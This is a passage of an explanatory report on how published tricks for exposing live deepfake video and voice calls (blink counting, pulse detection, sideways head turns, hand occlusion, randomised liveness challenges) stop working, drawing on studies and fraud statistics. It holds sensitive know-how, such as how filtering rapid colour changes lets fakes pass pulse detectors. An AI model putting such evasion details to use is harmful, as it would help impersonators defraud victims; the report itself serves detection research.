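# How fast published detection tricks for real-time deepfakes stop working

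## How a live deepfake is made and what it means for a trick to stop working

A real-time deepfake is a synthetic face or voice that software produces fast enough for conversation on a live call. The common video type is the face swap, which replaces the face in each frame with another person's and keeps the original movements. Every such fake has a driver, the real person in front of the camera whose movements or speech control it. *GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022) cites a victim in China who sent $620,000 to someone impersonating a friend on a video call. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee joined a call with a deepfake of its chief financial officer.

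People reported losses of $20.877 billion to the US Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of that, $893 million came from 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI. These also include chatbot-written romance scams and fake celebrity endorsements, so the share that involved a live deepfake is unknown.

Since 2018, researchers, journalists and security firms have published tricks for exposing a live deepfake. Some involve looking or listening for a tell, meaning a visible or audible flaw such as a face that never blinks. Others use a liveness challenge, a request to do something on the spot, such as turning the head or putting a hand in front of the face. Most of these tricks rely on a weakness in one step of the software's process.

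### One frame through a face swap

Mittal and colleagues describe the parts that live face-swap tools have in common. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes one popular program in detail. DeepFaceLab trains the face-swap model, and a companion program, DeepFaceLive, applies it to a webcam stream.

A live deepfake starts with frames from an ordinary webcam. Computer graphics researchers usually count 30 frames a second as real time, but Mittal and colleagues consider 15 enough for a video call. At that rate, the software must finish a frame about every 67 milliseconds.

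A neural network called a face detector draws a box around the driver's face. Another network marks landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. DeepFaceLab has one landmark method for ordinary poses and another, with built-in information about the face's three-dimensional shape, for heads turned so far that one side is hidden. It can also smooth the landmarks from frame to frame, because Petrov and colleagues found that a steady result depended mainly on steady landmarks.

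The software next aligns the face by rotating, resizing and shifting it until its landmarks match a standard template. The generating network therefore always receives a face in roughly the same position. A point *x* in the frame moves to *y = sRx + t*, where *s* is the change of size, *R* the rotation and *t* the shift. The software later uses the inverse, *x = R⁻¹(y − t)/s*, to put the new face where the old one was.

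The new face comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. The survey *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) describes the classic swap, in which both people share one encoder, *E*, but the victim has one decoder, *D₁*, and the driver has another, *D₂*. Training pushes *D₁(E(victim))* to look like the victim's picture and *D₂(E(driver))* to look like the driver's. Because *E* encodes both people's faces, its numbers come to describe what the two faces can share, such as an open mouth or a raised eyebrow, while each decoder supplies one person's looks. During the call, the software computes *D₁(E(driver))*, which gives the victim's face with the driver's expression.

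This design needs a lot of material and training. According to Mittal and colleagues, DeepFaceLab needs about 4,000 varied images of the victim and up to a week of training for each new identity. Newer tools need neither. FaceFusion, a free program, uses a face-recognition network to take the identity from a few reference photos. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested it on live sessions in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*.

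A segmentation network then marks which pixels to replace, producing a mask of the visible face that may leave out hair, glasses or fingers. The program reverses the alignment, adjusts the colour of the new face to match the skin around it, and blends the border. DeepFaceLab also sharpens the result, because generated faces tend to be too smooth and lack moles or wrinkles.

Finally, the frame goes to a virtual camera, software that the computer treats as a webcam, and the meeting program reads the altered video from there. The attacker needs no access to the meeting service or the network, and no specialized hardware. Mittal and colleagues measured DeepFaceLab at 1.2 frames a second on an eight-core processor alone, and at 23.5 with a consumer graphics card added.

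### A voice in short chunks

Live voice conversion is roughly the audio equivalent of a face swap. The software keeps the driver's words but changes the voice. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an encoder compresses a short stretch of the driver's speech, a converter shifts it towards the victim's voice, and a decoder turns it back into sound. Before the call starts, the system extracts the features the converter needs from a recording of the victim.

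The software has to wait for a full chunk of the driver's speech before converting it. X-VC waits for 120 milliseconds of new speech, 20 more to smooth the join with the previous chunk, and 100 of look-ahead, which is sound from just after the chunk that helps the model convert the chunk accurately. Computing takes another 58 milliseconds, for a total of 298 before any network delay. *MeanVC* (2025) describes a smaller model that uses a 160-millisecond chunk and takes 51.5 milliseconds to compute, or 211.5 in all.

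The wait can be much shorter still. Earlier systems needed look-ahead partly to get a stable reading of the speaker's pitch. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-VC*, trained their model on speech that another program had already anonymised while keeping much of its melody. They found that the model then gained less than 3% from up to 80 milliseconds of future sound. They removed the look-ahead and convert speech in 20-millisecond steps, compared with waits of 40 to 60 milliseconds for three earlier systems. These figures exclude computing time, which appears to be small, since the model takes about 63 milliseconds on a server processor to convert one second of speech.

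### Which step produces which tell

| Tell | Where it arises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A visible or shifting edge around the face | Masking and blending | The new face does not fit the driver's head, or the colours differ at the border |
| Distortion at extreme angles | Landmarks, alignment and generation | Part of the face is out of sight, and the training pictures were mostly frontal |
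| A hand that smears or disappears | Masking | The software paints the new face over the hand |
| Light that does not match the room | Generation and colour correction | The new face does not pick up the light on the driver's face |
| Late reactions, or lips out of step with the voice | The whole chain, including the virtual camera | Each step adds time, and picture and sound may take different amounts of it |

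The lighting problem comes from the network's design. Petrov and colleagues concede that the plain version, with one encoder and two decoders, does not carry over enough of the driver's lighting, and they offer a more complex version to fix this. Colour correction helps match skin tone by sampling the driver's forehead and neck, but the effect of a lamp that lights only one side of the face is harder to copy.

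Delay is the least specific of the five. In live sessions run by Firc and colleagues, six volunteers typically took about a second longer to complete each challenge with a swapped face than without one (range 0.2 to 1.6 seconds). That extra time includes synthesis, processing by the virtual camera and any hesitation by the driver. A mismatch between sound and picture is easier to identify. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips did not move in time with the speech and a cough or sneeze did not match the picture.

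How strongly a tell shows depends on the people as well as the program. If the driver's eyes are further apart than the victim's, or the nose has a different shape, the new face may stretch or look rigid. Firc and colleagues matched their volunteers to the impersonated people by gender and ethnic group, because mismatches in these break a swap most reliably. A careful fraudster can do the same, or recruit a driver who resembles the victim, so a trick demonstrated on a badly matched pair will look more effective than it is.

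### Three ways for a trick to fail

The simplest way for a trick to fail is for the fake to copy the signal it checks from the driver, the live person behind the swap. That person blinks, smiles and turns when asked, and a good swap reproduces all of it. Firc and colleagues conclude that a check which only verifies motion is not sufficient, though it will stop a recording made in advance. Nobody had to build a countermeasure for this, because a face swap is designed to copy the driver. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, define the task as changing the identity while preserving expression, pose, gaze and lighting, and they grade competing programs on how closely each output follows the original on those points. A trick that looks for errors in any of them is looking for errors that developers already measure and try to reduce.

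A trick may also stop working because a tool gains a component that handles the situation the trick relies on. The standard example is the occlusion mask, which finds objects in front of the face, such as a hand, and leaves them unaltered. FaceFusion offers one as an option, and in Firc and colleagues' sessions a hand over the face made its fakes harder to detect than sitting still did. The trick may still catch a fraudster who runs an older program or leaves the option off.

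The third way a trick stops working is that a new kind of generator no longer has the weakness it relies on. Most live swaps work on each frame separately, which can make the face flicker. StreamingSwap, built by Luo and colleagues, generates several frames together and uses the driver's video as a guide throughout. It runs at about 21 frames a second on one high-end consumer graphics card and stays stable for videos of up to 10 minutes. It followed the original head pose and lighting somewhat more closely than InSwapper, a widely used frame-by-frame model. However, it looked less like the person it was imitating, with a similarity score of 0.577 against 0.735, and its delay was 1.78 seconds against 0.05. Waiting for a batch of frames adds delay, just as waiting for a chunk of speech does. A fraudster who switched to this version of StreamingSwap would have some of the flicker removed, but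 there would be a long pause before every reaction.

Other new generators do not paste a face onto the driver's head. Li, Pun and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaLive! Expressive Portrait Image Animation for Live Streaming*, animate a whole portrait from a single photo, using only the driver's facial motion and head position. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Knot Forcing*, report real-time portrait animation on consumer-grade graphics cards. Because there is no border between the victim's face and the driver's head, looking for a blending edge no longer works. The same change probably leaves tricks that use the driver's hands working as well as before. PersonaLive's description includes no way for the driver's hand to appear in the picture, and an older portrait animator that Mittal and colleagues tested failed most challenges other than head movement.

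A caller may also refuse the challenge, saying that the camera is bad, the request is silly or there is no time. Mittal and colleagues count a challenge as a complete failure if the video does not show the requested action, whatever the picture quality. This is sensible because the software sometimes drops an action that the driver did perform, and the output still looks clean. The rule suits an online exam or a bank's identity check, where the service can insist. It is much harder to apply when the caller claims to be the recipient's boss, and honest people refuse odd requests too. Studies can easily miss this problem. Firc and colleagues, for instance, left out sessions that ran over time and did not count them, so their results describe only callers who finished the challenges.

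### Four dates in a trick's life

To say how long a trick lasted, one has to say which event ended it. There are four dates worth keeping apart:

- the publication of the trick
- the first counterexample, when someone shows a fake that passes
- the point at which widely available tools handle the case
- the point at which ordinary fraudsters use those tools

These dates can be years apart and need not come in that order. In 2020, Petrov and colleagues described a network that could separate fingers from a face. When Mittal and colleagues proposed the hand as a challenge in 2022, it still spoiled most of the DeepFaceLab fakes in their tests. The existence of a component therefore doesn't show that a trick has stopped working, because the component may be optional, hard to configure or not good enough. Dating the third event requires testing the tool as people actually run it.

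The last date matters most to potential victims and has the weakest evidence. Papers and software releases are dated, but fraudsters don't publish when they start using a technique. The FBI's comparison of complaints from people over 60 shows that it did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024, so there is no official trend to consult. The FBI also notes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved. For most tricks, the evidence can show only that ordinary fraudsters could have beaten them from a certain date, not that they did.

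### Scores, missed fakes and false alarms

Detection tricks rarely stop working all at once, and researchers usually track the decline with AUC. For a detector that gives each caller a suspicion score, AUC is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine caller. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a detector that scores every fake above every genuine caller.

Suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three genuine callers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a fake with a genuine caller. The fake scores higher in every pair except the one that matches the 0.4 fake with the 0.6 caller, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

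Acting on the scores requires a cut-off. At 0.5, the detector misses one fake (0.4) and raises one false alarm (0.6). Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 catches every fake but keeps the false alarm, while raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm but still misses the fake. The AUC is 0.89 at every cut-off. It measures how well the scores separate the two groups, so it doesn't show which mistakes a particular service will make.

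Firc and colleagues tested a complete system, with automatic detectors and random challenges, on 72 attacks and 36 genuine sessions. It missed two of the attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of the genuine sessions (11.1%). These figures are rough because there were only 36 genuine sessions, from six people. One more wrongly rejected session would have raised the false-alarm rate by almost three percentage points.

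Even so, they show why false alarms matter. Suppose a bank used a test with the same error rates to screen 10,000 callers, 10 of whom were fake. It would catch nearly all 10 but also reject about 1,110 genuine customers. Fewer than one in a hundred of the rejected callers would be fake.

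## 2018 to 2025: blinking and the pulse

Two of the earliest detection tricks look for signs of a living body. People blink involuntarily every few seconds, and their skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat. Early deepfake software had no step to reproduce either, so researchers proposed both as ways to tell a real face from a synthetic one. Their work used recorded videos, but the same reasoning applies to a face swap on a live call.

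### Why early fakes rarely blinked

In June 2018, Li, Chang and Lyu posted *In Ictu Oculi*, which proposed exposing fakes by counting blinks. Their explanation starts with the pictures used to train the software. A healthy adult blinks every 2 to 10 seconds, for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. At the average resting rate of 17 blinks a minute, the eyes are at least partly closed 3% to 11% of the time, and Li and colleagues estimated that a random photo has about a 7.5% chance of catching a blink. The share among photos online is lower still, because people seldom publish a picture of someone with their eyes shut.

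A program trained on such photos has thousands of examples of open eyes and hardly any of closed ones, so the decoder that supplies the victim's looks tends to draw the eyes open when the driver blinks.

To count blinks, the software finds the face, aligns it and cuts out a rectangle around each eye. One neural network turns each cut-out into a list of visual features. A second network processes these lists in order, keeping information from earlier frames, and estimates the probability that the eye is closed. The earlier frames help when a single frame is ambiguous, for example because the eye is small in the picture. If a blink has just ended, the eye is probably open in the next few frames. The software counts a blink when the probability rises above 0.5 for fewer than seven frames, or about a quarter of a second.

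Li and colleagues compared this with a simpler measure, the eye aspect ratio:

EAR = (‖p₂ − p₆‖ + ‖p₃ − p₅‖) / (2‖p₁ − p₄‖)

Here *p₁* and *p₄* are the corners of the eye, and the other points form two pairs on the upper and lower lids. The ratio falls towards zero as the eye closes. On test videos with 32 blinks, the network with memory reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for an image network alone and 0.79 for the ratio. These figures measure how well each method distinguished closed eyes from open ones, not how well it detected deepfakes.

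There is less evidence on deepfakes themselves. In the published version of the paper, Li and colleagues took 49 clips of interviews and presentations and made a fake from each. They counted 34.1 blinks a minute in the originals and 3.4 in the fakes. The clips averaged 10 seconds, so the totals were roughly 280 blinks and 28. All the fakes fell below 10 blinks a minute, the rate the researchers took as normal.

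Some speakers in genuine videos would also fall below the cut-off. According to the June version, people blink only about 4.5 times a minute while reading (it is printed as a rate per second, evidently a slip), and many politicians on video are probably reading. Li and colleagues did not report how many genuine videos their cut-off would reject.

### The earliest fakes that blinked

Lyu expected the trick to be temporary. In *Detecting 'Deepfake' Videos in the Blink of an Eye*, an article for general readers, Lyu warned that forgers could add blinking by training on video or on pictures with closed eyes. The published paper contains a similar warning about "sophisticated forgers". Lyu also wrote in the article that the method had "an over 95 percent detection rate", without explaining what the rate measured. The article had appeared by 5 September 2018, the date of a reprint on The World's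 *Siwei Lyu* page.

At least one research system could already produce a fake that blinked. In *Deep Video Portraits*, Kim, Garrido and colleagues (2018) transferred an actor's head position, expression, gaze and blinks to a video of someone else. Their network learned from a few minutes of video of the target, so it did not depend on published photos. They posted the paper in May 2018, shortly before the blinking paper, and published it in a journal that August.

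The date is therefore firm. The system copied a real actor's blinks, so their timing should have been natural. But it was a laboratory system that re-animated a whole portrait, and the public was using much cruder face-swap software.

Vougioukas, Petridis and Pantic (2018), in *End-to-End Speech-Driven Facial Animation with Temporal GANs*, described a second system, which generated a talking head from one photo and a speech recording, with no actor to copy. They trained the generator against two other networks, one of which checked whether a whole sequence moved like a real face. They also compared the output with the original video pixel by pixel, but only in the lower half of the picture. Comparing the whole face would have penalised every blink that did not match the original's timing, and the network would have learned to keep the eyes still.

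The first version of the paper dates from May 2018. The July revision cites a blink-based detector as an example of how missing expressions give a fake away, so by then at least one group building generators knew about the trick. Their generator took about 7 milliseconds per frame on a graphics card, fast enough for a live call. In a follow-up, *Realistic Speech-Driven Facial Animation with GANs* (2019), the same researchers tested for natural blinking, among other qualities.

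According to a popular account, forgers fixed the flaw within weeks of the blinking paper, but this is hard to tie to a dated video. About a year later, Lyu wrote that "the latest generation of deepfakes has adapted", but did not name a program or give an example. The statement appeared in The Conversation's *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them*, which The World reprinted on 26 June 2019. By then Lyu's group had moved on to other flaws, such as the traces left by resizing and rotating a synthetic face.

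Ordinary users probably removed the blinking flaw without trying to. In September, Lyu (2019), in *Online Imposters and Disinformation*, told a US congressional committee that a few good videos of about a minute each, downloaded from social media, were enough to train a decent deepfake. A minute of video normally contains a dozen or more blinks. Lyu still listed unrealistic blinking among the useful cues. This was reasonable because older and cruder fakes were still around. University at Buffalo's *How to stop AI deepfakes from sinking society — and science* (2023) described blinking errors as a problem that generators had since fixed.

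### Measuring a pulse with a camera

In their June version, Li and colleagues had named the pulse as another signal that deepfake software did not account for. Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so skin reflects slightly less light when a heartbeat pushes more blood into it. Doctors measure this change with a sensor placed on the skin, a technique called photoplethysmography. Remote photoplethysmography, or rPPG, measures it with an ordinary colour camera.

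The change is too small to see, so the software averages the colour of many skin pixels in each frame. This gives three series of numbers, for red, green and blue. A common method called CHROM, which Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, set out, divides each series by its average over time and then combines them:

X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

pulse signal = X − αY, where α = σ(X)/σ(Y)

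Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much a series varies. If the light dims, red, green and blue all fall by about the same proportion, so *X* and *Y* fall together and the subtraction removes most of the change. Blood affects the three colours by different amounts, so some of its effect remains. Finally, the software looks for the strongest rhythm within the range of human heart rates. A peak at 1.2 cycles a second, for example, means 72 beats a minute.

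Ciftci, Demir and Yin (2019) built a deepfake detector, *FakeCatcher*, on the claim that fakes do not preserve biological signals, either over time or across the face. It extracts pulse signals from three regions of the face, arranges them into image-like maps and classifies the maps with a neural network. Ciftci and colleagues reported accuracies of 96%, 94.65%, 91.5% and 91.07% on four collections of videos, and said the method did not depend on which program had made the fake.

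Reported results were even better for later detectors. *PulseGuard* (2026) reports that the detector DeepFakesON-Phys reached an AUC of 0.999 on Celeb-DF-v2, a standard collection of face swaps.

### A heartbeat copied from the driver

In *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues (2025) tested the central claim. They filmed 12 people in a studio with even white lighting, 10 to 20 times each, while they talked, read or chatted with the supervisor. For some of them, the researchers also recorded an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity, and used a pulse sensor on the skin, so they could compare the pulse the camera picked up with the real one.

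The team made 858 fakes from these recordings with a classic two-decoder autoencoder, and another 32 with the live program DeepFaceLive.

To measure the pulse, they first warped every frame onto a fixed mesh of 918 triangles, so that head movements would not look like colour changes. They then analysed 10 seconds of video at a time. Shorter stretches were less reliable, with the standard deviation of the error rising from 1.39 beats a minute at 10 seconds to 4.15 at five. To remove flicker and compression noise, they measured the same frequencies in two patches of background and subtracted them.

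| Videos | Average heart-rate error, beats a minute | Median correlation with the driver's heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 1.80 | – |
| Autoencoder fakes | 1.85 | 0.55 |
| DeepFaceLive fakes | 3.24 | 0.89 |

For a fake, the error is the difference between the heart rate read from the video and the driver's measured heart rate. The correlation shows how closely the two rise and fall together, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. DeepFaceLive had a worse error but a better correlation. That can happen if a few badly misread stretches raise the average error without changing the median correlation, and with 32 videos a few would be enough.

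The ratio of pulse to noise was roughly a quarter lower in the fakes (−3.35 decibels) than in the genuine videos (−1.97 decibels). In one recording, the driver's pulse was twice as strong as a flicker in the background, while in the fake the two were about equal. Fraunhofer HHI's press release, *Deepfakes Now Have a Heartbeat* (2025), describes the heart rates as having "matched exactly", but a median correlation of 0.55 does not support that.

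A face swap starts from a driving video of a living person, so it can pick up that person's heartbeat. When the person's skin reddens slightly, the encoder receives a slightly redder face, and the decoder has learned to reproduce differences in colour and light. Colour correction probably also helps. Seibold and colleagues mention researchers who have deliberately added or altered pulse signals, but none of the fakes in the Seibold team's own experiment needed this. Peter Eisert, a member of the team, told BBC Science Focus that a pulse in the driving video "can now be transferred to the deep fake video".

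Studio recordings are much cleaner than video calls, and compression can destroy the pulse signal. With fakes from FaceForensics++, an older and heavily compressed collection, the correlation with the driver's pulse ranged from −0.23 to 0.91. Seibold and colleagues extracted some implausible heart rates from such material, even from genuine videos. A missing pulse is therefore weak evidence of a fake on a poor connection.

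Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026) found the same pattern with other programs in a larger study, *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*. They used two programs, one of them FaceFusion, to make 594 face swaps from 198 recordings of 81 people who had worn pulse sensors. The average heart-rate error was 3.13 beats a minute in the real videos and 5.70 in the swaps, so a good part of the driver's pulse remained in the swaps.

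Yang and colleagues also made 594 fakes by motion transfer, which animates a picture of one person with another person's movements. The error for these fakes was 12.51. The researchers had no pulse recordings for the people who supplied the movements, so they compared each fake with the pulse of the person in the picture. The result shows that this pulse was mostly lost, but not whether any of the other person's pulse came through.

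### What the pulse detectors were picking up

If face swaps carry a pulse, it is odd that detectors looking for a missing one did so well. An early clue came in 2020 when, as Seibold and colleagues point out, FakeCatcher's developers reported that frequencies from 4.68 to 15 cycles a second separated real from fake videos better than those of the human heart. The lower end of that range corresponds to a heart rate of about 280 beats a minute.

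Harraq and Aldwairi investigated this in November 2026, using a crude CHROM signal and RhythmFormer, a neural network trained to recover a pulse. The fakes included talking faces, which software animates from a single photo and a soundtrack. No filmed person drives these fakes, so they should be the easiest for a pulse detector to catch.

The crude signal separated the deepfakes from real videos with an AUC of 0.998, compared with 0.869 for the dedicated pulse network. A heartbeat cannot explain the crude signal's better result, because the signal worked equally well on the background, where there is no skin, and better at 4 to 12 cycles a second (0.992) than at heart-rate frequencies (0.943). When Harraq and Aldwairi shuffled the frames, the AUC fell to 0.521. The classifier was using small, rapid colour changes between frames, which the generator had introduced.

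Two experiments support this reading. Adding an artificial pulse to the fakes raised the share that passed as real only from 2.0% to 2.5%. Filtering out the fastest colour changes let 97% of them through. A forger could apply such a filter without knowing anything about blood flow.

Results on face swaps were much weaker. RhythmFormer scored 0.509, which is close to guessing. The crude signal reached 0.888, but only 0.547 when restricted to heart-rate frequencies. Harraq and Aldwairi also re-created real videos with LivePortrait, a portrait animator. Generating the whole face from a single frame added the rapid colour changes (AUC 0.931), while rebuilding each frame from itself added almost none (0.582). Most live face swaps also work from the driver's current frame, which would explain why they show less of this colour change.

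The detectors also scored poorly on new material. Face-based detectors trained on one collection labelled more than 99% of the real videos in another as fake. They had largely learned to recognise where a video came from. Harraq and Aldwairi did not rerun FakeCatcher, so its published accuracies may have a different explanation, but those accuracies are poor evidence that it detects a missing heartbeat.

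### Blood flow across the face

Seibold and colleagues proposed replacing the single pulse with a map of how blood moves through the face. Blood reaches different parts of the face at slightly different times, and the delays follow the layout of the blood vessels. A swap might reproduce the overall rhythm but get these local patterns wrong. FakeCatcher also compared regions, but it relied on the pulse being absent or disordered, while the new method is meant for fakes with a believable heart rate.

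In a first experiment, the team trained a neural network on maps of local pulse signals from part of their own data and got an AUC of 0.874. They called the result preliminary and expect attackers to try to imitate blood-flow patterns too.

The two 2026 studies do not settle whether regional blood flow can reveal a deepfake, because both averaged their measurements over the whole face, which discards the differences between regions. Harraq and Aldwairi used average colour as a crude signal. Yang and colleagues combined their averaged pulse features with head movement, gaze and facial muscle activity. Their detector reached an AUC of 0.928 on face swaps and 0.968 on motion transfer, which suggests that pulse features can still contribute to a detector. A proper test for live calls would need compressed video from programs that the detector had not seen in training.

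### How the two failures differ

Blinking was easy to fix. The software needed examples of closed eyes, which video supplied, and Lyu had explained this publicly within about three months of the paper. Anyone could then check the result by watching the fake blink. The pulse came back as a by-product when developers made faces follow the driver's colour and lighting more closely, because this also copied the faint changes caused by the heartbeat.

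The failure of the pulse test is harder to date. Seibold and colleagues published in April 2025, but they found plausible heart rates in most of the fakes they examined from KoDF, a collection released in 2021. KoDF has no sensor recordings to confirm those readings, and the team could not identify the driver behind each fake. They also cite a 2019 study that found something like a heart rate in deepfakes. Good face swaps may therefore have passed a simple pulse test for years before anyone checked them against an ECG, and a bank using such a test would have had no visible sign that the test had stopped working.

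## 2022 to 2024: head turns and hands, from press tips to tested challenges

Blinking and pulse can be checked without asking the caller to do anything. In 2022, researchers and journalists began to recommend liveness challenges, which involve asking the caller to do something that the software of the time handled badly and watching the picture. The best-known requests were to turn fully sideways and to put a hand in front of the face. Both exposed many fakes made with the tools of 2022 to 2024, largely because of weaknesses in those particular tools.

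### The sideways turn

On 8 August 2022, Metaphysic, a London start-up known for its Tom Cruise deepfakes, published "To Uncover a Deepfake Video Call, Ask the Caller to Turn Sideways" by the technology writer Martin Anderson. Mind Matters' *A Novel Trick for Detecting Deepfakes* quotes from Anderson's article. He suggested a turn of "more than a second or two", according to *How to spot a deepfake?*, a news article about the tip.

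The evidence was a demonstration by Bob Doyle, who hosts a YouTube show about face swapping and used DeepFaceLive to take on the faces of several celebrities. *Face biometrics' limitations with profile images could help deepfake detection*, published by Biometric Update, reports that most of the swaps stayed convincing at fairly sharp angles but became distorted at a full 90 degrees. Doyle's real profile also showed through in all of them, probably because a face swap replaces the inside of the face and leaves the rest of the user's head unchanged. Because the demonstration involved only one person and a handful of models, it could not show how often the turn would miss a fake.

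Part of the failure came from the landmarks, which the software uses to align the face. Anderson reported that the usual landmark program, Facial Alignment Network, was unreliable at sharp angles. Most programs that work on flat images place only 50% to 60% as many landmarks on a profile as on a face seen from the front, because one eye and half the mouth are hidden. The program may then estimate where the hidden features are. The Next Web's *Want to spot a deepfake video caller?* (2022) quotes Anderson describing landmarks that "leap out" to any pixels that might be the missing eye. A wrong estimate can warp the whole face, and a different wrong estimate in the next frame makes it flicker.

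The other cause was that most people have few photos of themselves in profile, and a decoder draws the victim well only from angles that its training pictures cover. Anderson pointed out that photographers avoid the angle and picture editors struggle to sell it. Film stars are an exception because hours of footage show them from every side. But the swaps still broke when Doyle impersonated celebrities, which suggests that the landmarks mattered at least as much as the lack of photos.

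With enough work, it was possible to fake a convincing side view of a face. The YouTuber DesiFakes had already put Jerry Seinfeld's face on a character in *Pulp Fiction*. According to The Next Web, this took extensive post-processing, and the original actor, Alexis Arquette, closely resembled Seinfeld in profile. A fraudster on a live call cannot retouch the video afterwards. Synthetic training pictures were another way around the shortage of real profile images, but most of the examples in the paper Anderson examined showed heads turned no further than about 80 degrees.

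The Next Web predicted that landmark systems with a three-dimensional model of the face might eventually produce good profile views. Petrov and colleagues had described a method of this kind in DeepFaceLab two years earlier, but Doyle's live swaps still failed.

The head-turn test depended on the caller turning all the way to profile. Banks' identity checks already asked customers to move their heads from side to side, and in May 2022 Sensity, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported that nine of ten widely used identity-check systems were severely vulnerable to face swaps. The fakes in Sensity's tests turned left and right but stopped short of a full 90-degree profile, as its chief executive, Giorgio Patrini, confirmed to Metaphysic. Asking a caller to "turn your head a little" therefore repeats a test that face swaps were already passing when Anderson's article came out.

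### Objects, hands and the price of each extra task

Yisroel Mirsky, who heads the Offensive AI Lab at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, set out a longer list of requests in *DF-Captcha* (Mirsky, 2022), a draft paper dated 19 August and based on a provisional patent application from January of that year. *Business execs are facing a new threat* (Kahn, 2022), published in *Fortune* on 3 September, described the list for general readers, along with the sideways turn.

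The visual tests in Kahn's article were:

- picking up a random object and moving it across the face
- covering part of the face with a hand
- stroking the hair
- bouncing an object
- lifting and folding the shirt

Mirsky expected the software either to lose the object or to distort the face badly. (Mirsky's tests for fake voices, such as whistling or humming a tune, rely on similar reasoning.)

The reasoning is that a model trained to produce one person's face from the front has seen few examples of anything else. Mirsky told Kahn that to show that person doing something unusual, the software would need thousands of examples of people doing it, which are hard to collect. Mirsky also argued that a network built for realistic faces is poor at physics, such as how cloth folds or water spills.

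Mirsky argued from this that the attacker has more work to do than the person taking the call. An attacker might train a model to handle a pencil passing in front of the face, but it would probably still fail with a mug, and the sideways turn would need more training. The person taking the call only has to think of another request. Suppose an attacker has mastered six out of ten tasks and the recipient picks three of them at random from the full ten. The chance that the attacker has prepared for all three is 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8, or one in six.

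That calculation assumes that each task needs its own preparation. But a pencil, a mug and a hand are all objects in front of a face, and a network that learns to separate the face from whatever covers it could handle all of them. The argument is stronger for tasks that interfere with different parts of the software, such as a full profile, which disrupts the landmarks, and a hand, which disrupts the mask.

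Mirsky's own trial was small and used a different kind of fake from Doyle's. Mirsky animated a single photo at 35 frames a second, tried a sample of the challenges and published screenshots of the results. This type of program generates the entire picture, so it has to make up any hand, hair or shirt that moves. A face swap changes only the face, so it leaves the video unaltered where the caller folds a shirt or bounces a ball well away from the face. Mittal and colleagues therefore left out such requests and tested only actions that involve the face.

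Another obstacle is embarrassment, since few employees want to ask their boss to fold an ear. Mirsky proposed an app that would play a recorded request, find the few frames that contain the response and compare them with footage of other people doing the same thing. It would then show the recipient the clip and a verdict. Mirsky described this as a design and had not yet built the detector.

Mirsky conceded that the weaknesses might shrink as the technology matured, but thought defenders could keep adding challenges. Kahn reported a similar warning from Mirsky and Hany Farid, a specialist in video authentication at the University of California, Berkeley. Both recommended the tests for high-stakes calls, such as those that could lead to a large payment.

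### When following an instruction proves little

Before live deepfakes were a practical threat, commercial identity checks used liveness challenges to stop people from holding up a photo or replaying an old video.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, tested leading commercial services against deepfakes and presented the results at a security conference that August. The services hardly ever accepted a replayed photo or video, but most were vulnerable to synthetic faces, including services that asked for a random series of head and face movements. The random order added only marginal security. Following an instruction such as "shake your head" proves little, because the fake copies the movements of the person controlling it. Penn State's *Deepfakes expose vulnerabilities in certain facial recognition technology* reports that the team informed the companies, and that one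 then announced a project on deepfake detection.

Li and colleagues observed that head movements often distort a synthetic video. The footage that the services accepted may therefore have contained signs of a fake, but a program that checks only whether the head moved would miss them. The researchers recommended asking for actions that are hard to produce with deepfake software, and checking the video for signs of synthesis and for breaks between frames.

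This separates whether the video showed the requested action from whether the face still looked real during it. A single "pass" can hide the difference, and a fake may fail on either point.

### How GOTCHA tested the gestures

*GOTCHA* reported scores for both questions, using far more videos than the earlier demonstrations. Its name is a play on CAPTCHA, the test websites use to block automated programs. The first version of the paper appeared in October 2022, and Mittal and colleagues presented the final version in Vienna in July 2024.

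They required a challenge to damage a live deepfake, to be possible during a call and to have details that can vary at random. "Turn your head 45 degrees to the left and 30 degrees down" is an example. The random details stop an attacker from preparing a polished clip in advance. The challenges fell into four classes:

- **Head movement**, such as nodding, turning or standing up, which takes the face away from the frontal views that are most common in training.
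- **Occlusion**, with a hand, sunglasses or a face mask, which the software may paint over or blend into the skin.
- **Facial deformation**, such as a finger pressed into the cheek, a protruding tongue or an exaggerated expression. Even a program that tracks 468 landmarks did not capture a deep dent in the cheek.
- **Illumination**, such as a flashing light, which can leave the new face lit differently from the head around it.

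The team filmed 47 people, most of them in their twenties, for five to six minutes each. They sat still while a camera moved around them, then performed a series of tasks, eight of which the researchers analysed. For the hand challenge, participants covered their eyes, then the left half of the face, then the right half, then the lower half.

The researchers made fakes from these recordings with three programs. LIA animates a portrait from a single picture. FSGAN swaps faces without being trained on the victim. For DeepFaceLab, the team trained a separate model for each participant on footage of that person sitting still. Each participant impersonated each of the others, giving 47 × 46 = 2,162 pairs for each challenge and program, minus a few failures. The collection had 56,247 videos, of which 409 were genuine. Because the participants were cooperative volunteers filmed in a controlled setting,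 the tests did not cover bad connections, excuses or refusals.

### Scoring by people

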